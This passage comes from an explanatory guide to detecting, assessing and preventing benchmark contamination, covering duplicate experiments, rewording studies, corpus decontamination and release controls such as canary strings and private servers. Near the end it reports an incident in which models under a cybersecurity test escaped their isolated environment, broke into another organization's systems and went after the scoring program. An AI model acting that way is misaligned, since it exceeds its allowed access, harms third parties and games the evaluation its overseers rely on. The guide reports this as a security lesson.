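| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
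| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The MuSR result is the most worrying for builders because accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points on the unseen half, as much as on the half with duplicates. Some of that gain came from the worked solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for the training examples. In a similar run with solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy reached about 82% instead of 86–87%.

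Results on the other benchmarks were weaker. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and combining paraphrases with shuffled clues and substituted categories lowered accuracy to about 28%. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's original training data. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could explain much of the gain.

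#### How realistic the dose was

Spiesberger and colleagues based their experiment with 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples on the rate they found for MBPP. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were real duplicates, or 4 in 10,000 passages. At that rate, Olmo 3's main fine-tuning dataset of 2 million examples would contain about 800 duplicates of each MBPP problem, which is plausible only under the broad definition of a duplicate. They then applied the rate to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates.

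They also duplicated 125 MuSR items at once, so the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, and trained the models for ten passes over the data. The table shows accuracy after the tenth pass.

| Model | Seen half, clean data | Seen half, with duplicates | Unseen half, clean data | Unseen half, with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5% | 69.4% | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% | 73.6% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
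| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3% | 77.6% | 63.3% | 74.7% |

The gains on unseen items were statistically significant in all three models. Olmo 3, though, showed no gain after five passes, and about half of its final gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The experiment shows that a modest number of duplicates can raise scores on held-out items. It is less useful for estimating how much this happens in commercial models.

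#### What this means for held-out sets

Benchmark builders often hope to detect contamination by comparing scores on public items with scores on held-out items of the same kind. In the first MuSR experiment, training on duplicates raised scores on both halves by more than 20 points but left them less than one point apart, so this comparison would not have revealed the contamination.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on only the main benchmark then suggests that the model has learned that benchmark's style of problem. Neither of their own controls was a good test of whether the skill had transferred, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and ARC-Challenge tests science knowledge.

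### Contamination or legitimate learning?

Training a model on reworded test items can raise its scores on the original test. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reworded test questions, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Most researchers would call that contamination, but the survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) reports that reworded items are still debated, because it is hard to tell whether a model's answer comes from recall or reasoning.

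Researchers disagree more sharply about whether problems that someone else wrote independently count as contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues count them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* takes a similarly broad view, based on whether the model has seen information close enough in meaning to point to the answer. The *IronLLM* developers don't count independently written examples, even closely related ones. Balepur and colleagues are narrower still and don't flag a page that contains only the knowledge behind an answer, because they reason that it would not lead a model to memorize the exact question.

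The argument for the broad view is that who wrote the training text doesn't change what a score means. If a model has trained on hundreds of puzzles of the type a benchmark uses, a high score is weak evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar one. In the MuSR experiment, training on similar but non-duplicate texts hardly helped, which suggests that the gain came from the specific structure of the puzzles.

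The argument for the narrow view is that people learn a subject by practicing related problems. The MBPP experiment supports this, since semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, as real programming skill would. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, treat contamination as an inherent part of learning. They found that models did worse on multiple-choice questions they had memorized than on others, and infer that rote memorization and real learning happen at the same time. But memorized questions may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that exposure is harmless.

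The experiments are inconclusive. The training texts classed as similar to MuSR had a similarity of at most about 0.4 and contained nothing like a MuSR puzzle, so it is not surprising that they did not help. The texts similar to MBPP came from a dataset that Olmo 3 had already trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to their own work, which is that developers may want to train on every common task, and a model that performs those tasks well is useful even if it generalizes poorly. They reply that developers should then say so, and that covering many tasks may still not be the same as being able to handle new ones.

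Whether a match in the corpus should disqualify a question depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Having seen the sphere formula in code is ordinary learning if the benchmark tests whether a model can write common short functions, but it undermines the score if the benchmark tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems. *SoftMatcha 2* gives a case in between. A MATH question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, and the corpus contains the same question with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. A model that learned the method from that page has learned some algebra, but a benchmark of original mathematical reasoning should not include the question.

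If a draft item has stayed private, a match in the training corpus is either text the item writer used, knowingly or not, or evidence that the task is common. The writer's notes can often show which.

### What a search by meaning costs

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in two days on eight GPUs, nearly all of it from a 1% sample of the pretraining data. At that speed, the full pretraining data would take roughly 200 days, while the three post-training datasets, about 4.4 gigabytes in total, would take less than an hour. It therefore makes sense to screen post-training data first, then a sample of web text on the benchmark's subject.

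Once the corpus is embedded, searching it again for a rewritten item takes almost no compute, but judging the candidates again takes more. Judging 100 candidates from each of five datasets takes 500 calls per item, or 250,000 for a draft of 500 items. Taking 20 candidates from each of three datasets cuts that to 30,000, but the CodeForces results show that a shallow search can miss the duplicates of most items.

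*SoftMatcha 2* offers a way to find lightly altered copies with less computation. Building its index took 53.8 hours on one large machine. Among 2,564 items from seven benchmarks, exact matching flagged 338, and a search that tolerates small differences flagged another 36. These extra matches were few enough to read by hand, and that reading confirmed 29. Of those, 18 had small changes in wording or punctuation and 11 had different numbers. The tool compares words one at a time, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

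### Tracing each item to its source

An embedding search may also miss the document an item came from, because a short question can resemble only one paragraph of a long report. A more reliable method is for item writers to record the address, date and version of each source as they work, along with the sentence that supports the answer. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmark validity, recommends checking whether common training corpora already contain a benchmark's source materials.

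*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how exposed a carefully built benchmark can be. Its 2,787 test questions cover 200 computer science papers from 2024. The questions come from reviewers' comments on OpenReview, a public site, and the answers come from the papers' own authors. The team also checked that every answer is in the final version of the paper. This makes the answers trustworthy, but it means the answer and an earlier wording of the question were public before the benchmark existed. A search for the finished questions could miss both, so the builder would need to search for the papers and the review pages.

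The models receive each paper during the test, so having trained on it should help less than it would in a closed-book exam. The best model, GPT-5, still scored only 68.2% on the main measure of correctness and completeness.

#### Whether the source states the answer

Finding a source in a corpus matters more if the source gives the answer outright. Take a medical item that asks which drug is dangerous for a patient with a certain mutation:

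| What the source says | What a model could gain from it |
|---|---|
| "Drug X is dangerous for patients with mutation M" | The answer itself |
| "Mutation M disables enzyme E" | One of the facts it needs |
| A general description of enzyme E | Background knowledge |

Angulo and colleagues recommend items that require combining several sources. In this example, one report could describe the mutation's effect on the enzyme, and another could state that drug X is safe only when the enzyme works. A model trained on both would still have to connect them. The builder should then search for text that combines the two facts, because a review article or a drug label may already state the conclusion. If one does, the item is no harder than a simple recall question.

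Testing whether a model can recite the source is a weaker check, because a model can remember a document's content without remembering its wording. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models fill in missing passages from public texts. Only 1,624 of about 1.28 million responses (0.13%) came close to reproducing the original wording, and the highest rate for any single model was 0.30%. This makes large-scale recitation unlikely, but the researchers say that more rigorous tests would give stronger guarantees.

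#### Comparing dates with training cutoffs

An item about a recent event needs a date as well as a source. Angulo and colleagues point out that tracing the item's sources is not enough, because they may all predate the outcome it asks about. Their remedy is to use outcomes that were still unknown at the model's training cutoff.

The relevant date is when the answer first became public, which may be well before the official announcement. Suppose a benchmark question is which of three drugs will succeed in a trial. The company announces the result on March 10, 2026, but a conference abstract revealed it on January 20. A model with a December 2025 cutoff has to predict the result, but one with a February 2026 cutoff may have learned it from the abstract, even though the announcement date makes the question look safe.

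The same item can therefore be a fair test for one model but test memory in a later one. If the builder stores the earliest public date with every item, an evaluator can select the items that are still valid for a given model. A margin of a few months after the model's reported training cutoff is sensible, since outsiders cannot verify that date.

### Items written by a language model

Many benchmark builders now use a language model to draft items. These drafts come without a list of sources, and the model may reproduce a question from its training data without any sign of it. *Measuring what Matters* singles out model-written items as a reason to check for contamination while building the benchmark.

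*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) tested whether a model asked to write new questions about passages from two reading-comprehension benchmarks would paraphrase the existing ones. The researchers compared 50 generated questions for each benchmark with the human-written questions on the same passage. They found no paraphrases among the 50 for CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation, and 9 among the 50 for DROP. They concluded that the original datasets were unlikely to be a significant source of contamination.

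That conclusion seems too relaxed for a benchmark builder. Nine in 50 is 18%, and with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. However, some of the nine may be coincidences rather than memorized questions, because a short passage supports a limited number of sensible questions. The comparison also covered only questions about the same passage, so it would have missed questions taken from elsewhere.

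The same overlap occurs in programming exercises, even without a shared passage. Yang and colleagues searched CodeAlpaca, a training dataset generated by GPT-3.5, and found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%). The model produced these without being asked for HumanEval problems, so a builder who asks a model for short programming tasks should expect some familiar ones too.

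Model-written drafts need the search by meaning more than human-written ones do, starting with older benchmarks on the same subject. The builder should also ask the model for the facts behind each item and find a real document that supports each fact, since the model may invent citations. Even after these checks, it is safer to have a model from a different developer attempt the drafts, because models from the same developer may have trained on the same text as the model that wrote them. The test model should not see any passage that accompanies an item, and the builder should look closely at any item it still answers correctly.

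## Acting on a match

After reading the matching text and ruling out false alarms, a builder can drop the item, rewrite it, replace it with a new one on the same subject, or keep it with a label that records the match. Replacing it is usually best for a private draft because no published scores depend on the old item, but this can be expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000. At that rate, 48 new questions would cost about $13,000, so it is worth identifying harmless matches before replacing items.

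### Which matches matter

Whether a match matters depends first on what the benchmark is meant to measure. For a test of geographical knowledge, an encyclopedia page that names Australia's capital is harmless. A quiz page that repeats the test's question and four options and gives the correct letter is a problem, because a model could learn the letter without learning the fact.

The builder should also check whether the answer appears with the question. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) searched samples of four web corpora for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, had the highest match rate, with 11.25% of its items matching text in the corpus FineWeb-Edu. But models receive the passage during the test, and a copy of the passage doesn't come with the "yes" or "no". Kim and colleagues could not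 dismiss the matches for MMLU, or for the science questions in SciQ, in the same way.

A question that appears on a page without its answer is less urgent to replace, but it isn't safe, because another page may have the answer or someone may later post it as a reply.

The number of copies mainly affects whether to rewrite or replace an item. If a question appears on hundreds of pages, rewording it may not be enough, because a model may have memorized the original well enough to match the new version to it. A low count is a poor reason to keep an item, because counts vary widely between crawls and even a few copies can raise multiple-choice scores.

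| What the builder finds | Sensible action |
|---|---|
| The question with its answer, in any wording | Replace the item, or drop it if nobody can write a new one |
| The question without an answer | Replace it if the budget allows, and otherwise keep it with a label |
| Only a passage that the model receives during the test | Keep it with a label |
| A source that states the answer, in a test of recall | Keep it |
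| A source that states the answer, in a test of reasoning | Change the question so that it needs a further step, then search again |
| A different problem with the same method | Keep it if the method is ordinary knowledge in the field, and replace it if the benchmark tests unfamiliar problems |
| Many drafts that match one website | Replace every item from that website, including those the search did not flag |

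A useful label records what the search found, where, and when. An evaluator can then calculate a model's score with and without the labeled items.

A near-copy of a leaked item can remain in the draft after the item is dropped. Bordt and colleagues looked for near-copies by comparing the correct answers to all their questions, allowing for small differences, and removed one question from each pair. If either question in a pair has leaked, the builder should remove both.

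### How dropping items changes a benchmark

People write more questions about well-known topics, so questions on those topics are more likely to have copies online. Dropping every question that has a match can therefore tilt a benchmark toward obscure topics. The table shows an invented medical benchmark whose builder drops 48 of 500 draft questions.

| Topic | Drafts | Dropped | Left | Share before | Share after |
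|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 200 | 36 | 164 | 40% | 36% |
| Rare diseases | 150 | 3 | 147 | 30% | 33% |
| Drug treatment | 100 | 8 | 92 | 20% | 20% |
| Medical ethics | 50 | 1 | 49 | 10% | 11% |

The shares change by only a few points, but common diseases lost 18% of their items and rare diseases lost 2%. The loss may be worse for individual topics. If most of the 36 dropped items were about diabetes, the benchmark may no longer test diabetes. The builder should make this table for the most detailed list of topics available, then write replacement items until each topic is back to its planned size.

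Removing matched questions can also change a benchmark's difficulty. Dropping the MMLU questions that Balepur and colleagues found online would have lowered their ten models' average score from about 79% to 75%, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether those questions were easier or had been memorized.

Model scores are therefore a poor way to check whether the remaining items are harder. Braun points out the same circularity in contamination audits, where matching items by difficulty works only if the models used to estimate difficulty have not seen those items. Expert ratings or results from human test-takers avoid the problem.

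A strict filter may also remove some of the best items. In the audit by Balepur and colleagues, questions from student exams were online more often than other questions but had far fewer writing flaws than those written by crowd workers or models. Braun argues that informative items tend to have properties that also make them likely to end up in a crawl.

Comparing flagged and unflagged items can be simple. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) does this for MMLU questions with suspected wrong answer keys, which made up 374 of 5,984 (6.25%). The rate was 4.70% in science and technical subjects and 6.98% elsewhere. The flagged questions were also much harder, with an average difficulty of +1.86 compared with −0.10 for the rest, on a scale where higher means harder. Dropping them all would therefore have made the set easier and slightly increased its share of science and technical questions.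 Repeating the paper's main analysis without the flagged questions gave nearly the same result.

#### Comparing with a random drop

Builders can also drop the same number of items at random and see whether the scores change as much. Balepur and colleagues did this 100 times for the 12 benchmarks they audited. GPT-5 averaged 87.8% on all the questions, 87.0% without the online ones and 87.1% after random drops. Removing the online questions thus had almost no more effect than removing questions at random.

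Filtering out badly written questions had a larger effect. GPT-5's score rose to 95.8%, and some models' ranks changed by as many as two places. But dropping questions at random also raised the score, to 91.6%. A random drop within one benchmark should leave its average about the same, so this rise probably comes from a change in the mix of benchmarks. The filter removed all of HellaSwag, on which the models averaged 78%, because each question broke at least two writing rules.

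Moore and Diana add that randomly dropping the same number of questions accounts for sampling variation but doesn't show that the flaws themselves caused the remaining difference, because the filtered questions may also differ from the others in content or difficulty.

### Rewriting questions to avoid contamination

Rewriting keeps the topic and takes less work than starting again. The largest attempt to build a benchmark this way is MMLU-CF, a 20,000-question alternative to MMLU. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public web pages and cleaned them. They then had GPT-4o rate the difficulty from 0 to 9 and selected questions mostly around level 6, which made the set harder than MMLU. Three models reviewed the quality of the remaining questions. Finally, the researchers changed the questions according to three rules:

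1. Reword the question.
2. Shuffle the answer options.
3. In half the questions, replace one randomly chosen option with "None of the other choices". If that option was the correct one, the new option becomes the correct answer.

The second and third rules make exceptions for questions that already end with "None of the above" or "All of the above". The table shows how accuracy changed as the researchers added each rule.

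| Rules applied | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Rewording | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Rewording and shuffling | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| All three | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF. Zhao and colleagues present this 14.6-point gap as a sign that their benchmark is both harder and free of contamination. But 8.2 points of the gap existed before they applied any of the rules, and that part reflects different and deliberately harder questions as well as any leakage of MMLU.

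The third rule caused the largest drop, 4.5 points for GPT-4o, but the format probably accounts for much of it. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in every question of two tests. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on a university entrance test that had never been public. Contamination can hardly explain the drop on the private test. Models seem to have trouble choosing this option, perhaps because it is rarely correct in the exams they have trained on.

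MMLU-CF's third rule replaces the correct option in about one question in eight (½ × ¼). In Sánchez Salido and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's accuracy on the English version of MMLU fell from 84% to 58%, a loss of 26 points. By a rough estimate, the same loss on an eighth of MMLU-CF's questions would lower the overall score by about 3 points, most of the 4.5-point drop.

Rewording and shuffling together lowered the three models' scores by about 2 to 2.5 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of memorized cues, since neither change should make a question harder. That is plausible, but rewording can also make a question less clear, and they had no model whose training data was known to exclude the originals. Their name for the benchmark, "contamination-free", is too strong, because every question came from a public web page and a model may have trained on the original and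 still recognize the new version.

#### Whether rewording works

Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of changing leaked questions. They fine-tuned ten models on the original questions from five benchmarks and compared the results before and after this deliberate contamination, using two measures:

- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change.
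- **Resistance** is the share of changed questions on which the clean and the contaminated versions of the model get the same result.

If a clean model answers 60 of 100 changed questions correctly, and the contaminated version answers those 60 and 15 more, their results differ on 15 questions, so resistance is 0.85. The table gives some of the MMLU results after light contamination, in which the models saw the benchmark once, mixed with other data.

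| Change | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 |
| Six kinds of rewording and option changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| A new question about how the same concepts relate | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Swapping in synonyms barely helped, and even the combination of six changes raised resistance by only 0.019. None of the 16 methods that kept the meaning was significantly better than doing nothing on all five benchmarks. But translation worked well on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, where it raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966. The four methods that changed the meaning were significantly better on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them.

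Their main conclusion is that no method scores well on both measures. This is a serious problem for repairing a published benchmark, but less so for a draft, which has no earlier results to preserve. A builder can accept low fidelity and write a different question about the same subject, which appears from the table to be much more effective than rewording the old one.

The high resistance of the new questions may be partly misleading. The model that wrote them also wrote the answer key, and when the key is wrong, the clean and the contaminated model are both marked wrong, which makes resistance look higher. Sun and colleagues also chose their "clean" models with three contamination detectors, a kind of test that often misses leaks. RepliQA avoids this problem because it came out in December 2024 and its facts are fictional.

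### New flaws in repaired questions

One rewrite in this study turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about voting in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another replaced a request for the products of a simple chemical reaction with a much harder question that required comparing the reaction with others of the same type.

Balepur and colleagues found similar damage in published benchmark repairs. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that adds wrong options written by a language model. Their automatic checks flagged implausible wrong options in 17% of its questions, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct answer in 22%, up from 10%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", and one of the added "wrong" options is "does not change". Models do worse on such questions because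 they have to guess which correct answer is in the key.

In GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, the share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between the question and its options rose from 68% to 79%.

The same team gave three language models questions from TruthfulQA, listed the flaws in each question, and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. Some of these flaws may be false alarms, because a language model checked the questions and its verdicts on writing flaws agree only moderately with people's.

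Human reviewers have found problems with revised questions too. Moore and Diana describe a test by Firoozi and colleagues in which GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revisions free of writing flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. Moore and Diana also report a study of 36 revised exam questions in which the researchers preferred the new versions, but ten outside reviewers saw no significant improvement overall. The two groups differed in training as well as independence, but the result is still a good reason to have outsiders compare the versions without knowing which is new.

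Of these repairs, only those by Sun and colleagues were attempts to remove contamination. But rewording a leaked question carries much the same risk, because it also changes text that someone had already checked. A rewritten item therefore needs the same full review as a new draft. Someone who has not seen the answer key should answer it, check that every other option is wrong, and confirm that it still tests what the original was meant to test. The builder then has to search the corpora for the new wording too.

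### When developers clean the corpus instead

Decontamination removes very little of a model developer's training data. Matches were so rare in the corpus for *K2-Horizon*, for example, that its developers could delete whole documents. A benchmark builder who drops 48 of 500 items, by contrast, loses almost 10% of the benchmark.

A scan of the training data for 208 benchmarks used a modified version of decon with 8-token n-grams and removed documents that scored at least 0.85. The main count is 197,149 matches in 88,625 removed documents, where each match pairs one document with one benchmark item. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. About 87% of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies. The scan found no matches for the 2025 AIME questions or GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA.

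Removing matches for only the 18 reported benchmarks is enough to protect the reported scores from exact copies in the training data. Scores on the other benchmarks don't have that protection, so anyone who later tests the models on one of them should search the training data first, which is possible because most of it is public.

*FLUX* removed the 243 documents in which decon had found items from nine benchmarks, but it also selected documents that resembled those benchmarks. It compared about a million documents with questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the test questions, and trained a classifier to recognize the most similar 10%. A document could enter the final corpus if either this classifier or a general quality filter rated it highly enough.

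Training on such text is legitimate, and many developers do something similar, but it can raise scores on the chosen benchmarks even if the text contains no copied questions. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by selecting the fifth of a corpus whose word frequencies best matched seven benchmarks. A model with 1.34 billion parameters trained on this selection scored 4.13 percentage points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on a random selection. When they first removed every document that their 13-word search had flagged, 3.40 points of the gain remained. On four other benchmarks, the selection made little difference overall.

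A developer can therefore truthfully report thorough decontamination and still have training data that favors particular benchmarks. Benchmark builders can't prevent this by removing the matching test items either. In the same experiment, removing the flagged test items instead of the training documents changed the gain by at most 0.05 points.

### Estimating how many items the search missed

Reading the matches shows how many are false alarms, but it does not reveal copies that the search missed. Moore and Diana recommend that experts also review unflagged items. In their example, an automatic test for faulty exam questions passed 92.9% of the good questions but caught only 35.3% of the bad ones.

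Suppose the search flagged 60 of the 500 medical drafts, and the builder confirmed 48 of these matches and dropped the items. The other 12 were false alarms. The benchmark now has 452 items: those 12 and the 440 that the search did not flag. The builder picks 100 of the 440 at random, searches for each one by hand, and finds copies of 4. The estimated number of contaminated items among the 440 is

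4/100 × 440 = 17.6

About 18 of the 452 items (4%) are therefore still contaminated. Before screening, about 66 of 500 (13%) were, so the search found roughly three quarters of them. If the builder also drops the 4 found by hand, about 14 contaminated items remain among 448.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 4 items. The 95% confidence interval for the missed share is about 1% to 10%, or 5 to 44 items.

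If a random sample of 100 unflagged items contains no copies, some of the rest could still be contaminated. When a share p of the unflagged items is contaminated, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about (1 − p)^100. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the 95% upper bound on the contaminated share is about 3%, or about 13 of the 440 items. Lowering the bound to 1% would require a clean sample of about 300.

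These calculations optimistically assume that the hand search finds every copy. If it finds only 80% of them, the 4 items found in the sample imply a true count of about 5, and the estimate rises from 18 to 22. The sample also has to be random, since picking the most suspicious items would make the estimate too high.

The builder should also check where the 4 missed items came from. If they all came from the same textbook, searching by hand for the rest of the items from that book will probably find more copies than checking another random sample would.

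## Releasing the benchmark without feeding the next corpus

Once the items have passed screening, the builder must decide how much of the benchmark to publish and in what form. Anything posted online in plain text may end up in the next crawl. Controls range from adding a marker to a fully public file to keeping every item on a private machine.

| Control | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
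| Canary string | Training on files that contain the string | The developer does not filter for it, or a copy leaves it out |
| Encrypted file with a published password | Crawlers that collect plain text | Someone reposts the decrypted items |
| "No derivatives" license | Reposting by users who respect the license | Few builders enforce it, and its scope is unclear |
| Gated download | Crawlers and anonymous downloads | An approved user reposts the items |
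| Withheld answers | Copying of the answer key | Someone else answers the public questions |
| Private server | Public copying of the questions | The model's provider receives them during the test |

### Canary strings

Canary strings became common after BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks released in 2022. Its files, and any discussion of the tasks, were supposed to include one hexadecimal string, which developers could filter for without a list of the items. Many later benchmarks included BIG-bench's string in their own, so that a filter for the original would catch them too. Reusing the string helps a new benchmark most, because no developer has it on a filter list yet.

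The canary string has no effect unless developers filter for it. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI found BIG-bench too compromised to use when it evaluated GPT-4. The forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that have reproduced the string, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model that reproduces the string must have trained on a document that contains it, but that document may have been a blog post about evaluation rather than the benchmark's tasks.

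According to the post, Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings and relies on other methods. The post treats this as the weaker approach. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagreed, because Google's filter looks for the benchmark questions and can catch copies without the string. The commenter would still prefer to use both methods, which seems right. A question pasted into a blog usually loses its canary, while a search for question text needs a list of benchmarks and can miss pages that discuss a question without quoting it.

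Adding a canary string takes almost no effort, yet Braun points out that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU all lack one. Builders should put the string in every file, and preferably in every item's record, so that partial copies still contain it.

### Encryption, licenses and gated downloads

Jacovi and colleagues recommend putting the test items in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. Anyone can open the archive, but a crawler collects only encrypted data. Compression without a password is not enough, because some crawling pipelines unpack compressed files automatically.

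Encryption protects only against accidents. Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers want clean tests and won't try to cheat, but a developer who wants to train on the items can use the password. The more common problem is probably a well-meaning user who decrypts the items and uploads them to GitHub with some evaluation code. To discourage this, Jacovi and colleagues suggest a license that forbids distributing adapted versions, such as Creative Commons CC BY-ND 4.0. It is doubtful that this license covers decrypted copies, because under its terms a mere change of format does not create an adaptation. A builder who wants to prevent such uploads should add an explicit term against reposting the items in plain text.

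Hugging Face offers gated downloads, which require users to log in or request access first. This keeps crawlers out, but approved users can still repost the file where crawlers can reach it. Sites that host datasets may also display the items in a preview, which defeats the purpose of encrypting the download. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want these sites to leave test data out of previews.

Papers can also leak items, because researchers often print a few solved examples, which others copy into their own papers and repositories. Jacovi and colleagues would treat such examples as test data and keep them out of plain text. A simpler precaution is to print only items that do not count toward the score.

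### Withholding answers or whole questions

A builder can publish the questions, keep the answers private, and score developers' predictions. This prevents anyone from copying the answer key, but a developer may still collect the questions from the web and have someone answer them, not knowing the questions belong to a benchmark. That risk has grown since Jacovi and colleagues described it in 2023, because developers can now use strong models to turn web questions into solved exercises automatically.

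Scoring services are also expensive to maintain, and if people must score the outputs by hand, the host often has to pay for everyone's evaluations. Researchers often avoid these services. Jacovi and colleagues randomly picked five datasets with hidden answers from the leaderboards of the Allen Institute for AI. They found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers cited the dataset but used its public development set instead of submitting results.

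Keeping the questions private as well gives stronger protection, but how much stronger depends on where the model runs. If the developer hands over the model, the evaluator can test it on a private machine without sending the questions anywhere. Developers of closed models rarely agree to this, so the evaluator usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, which may log it.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues note that a model provider can store every test question exactly, whereas a student remembers only part of a school exam. Jacovi and colleagues would refuse to test a closed model unless its provider offers a way to exclude the questions from training. A benchmark builder who followed that advice strictly might have to leave out some of the models that people most want to compare.

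A private server can also fail because of the model under test. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organization's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring program. One incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that network isolation is not a complete safeguard when the model is good at hacking.

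### Holding back a random share of the items

The builder can still share the random held-out set that Braun recommends, either in a separate release or only with people who agree not to redistribute it. If a model later scores much higher on the public items than on the held-out ones, it has probably trained on the public items.

The random choice is what makes this comparison valid. Suppose that a builder has 500 finished items and draws 100 to hold back. A model that has seen none of them would give the same answers whichever 100 the builder had drawn, so only the luck of the draw can separate its two scores. Statisticians call the two groups exchangeable. The typical size of a gap due to luck is about

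√( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where p is the share of all items the model gets right, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of public and held-out items. For a model that answers 70% correctly, with 400 public and 100 held-out items, this comes to 5.1 percentage points. Gaps of more than about 10 points in either direction would then occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 4,000 public and 1,000 held-out items, the threshold falls to about 3 points. A small held-out set can therefore reveal only a large effect.

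No formula applies if the builder holds out hand-picked items, the best items, or the items that arrived last. Writing a matching set later has the same weakness. Braun gives the example of GSM1k, 1,000 new problems written to resemble GSM8K in human success rate, number of steps and size of the answer. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. That gap could come from memorization, a difference in difficulty that the matching missed, or training that fitted the models to GSM8K's style.

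The builder should screen and repair the items before splitting them at random into public and held-out parts, so that both parts have gone through the same checks. If several items share a source or template, the builder should keep them all in the same part. Otherwise, a leaked public item may help a model answer related held-out items and hide the gap between public and held-out scores.

Even with a perfect draw, comparing scores on the two parts cannot replace screening, because source documents that were online before release help a model equally on both. The comparison can also miss training on reworded items, which raised scores about equally on both halves of MuSR in experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues.

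### Who holds the private items

Some person or organization has to hold the private items, and everyone else has to trust that holder. To limit how much trust this takes, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's *content* private and publishing its *design*. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for scoring answers and combining the scores into one number. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

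Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Outside experts monitor how the questions perform. NIST's face recognition tests are similar. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the companies never see and publishes detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups. NIST sells no face recognition software, which makes its secrecy easier to accept.

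Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards also use unpublished questions, and Scale tries to exclude models that may have been exposed to the prompts through earlier API calls. However, Scale also sells training data to AI developers. That data may resemble its test questions even if nobody copies one, because Scale designs both. Scale describes its general method, but outsiders cannot check for such a resemblance without seeing the questions.

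Stanford University's HELM publishes its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring code for 42 test scenarios. This lets anyone check a result, but crawlers can also collect the items. HELM's medical version, however, withholds some items to protect patients' privacy.

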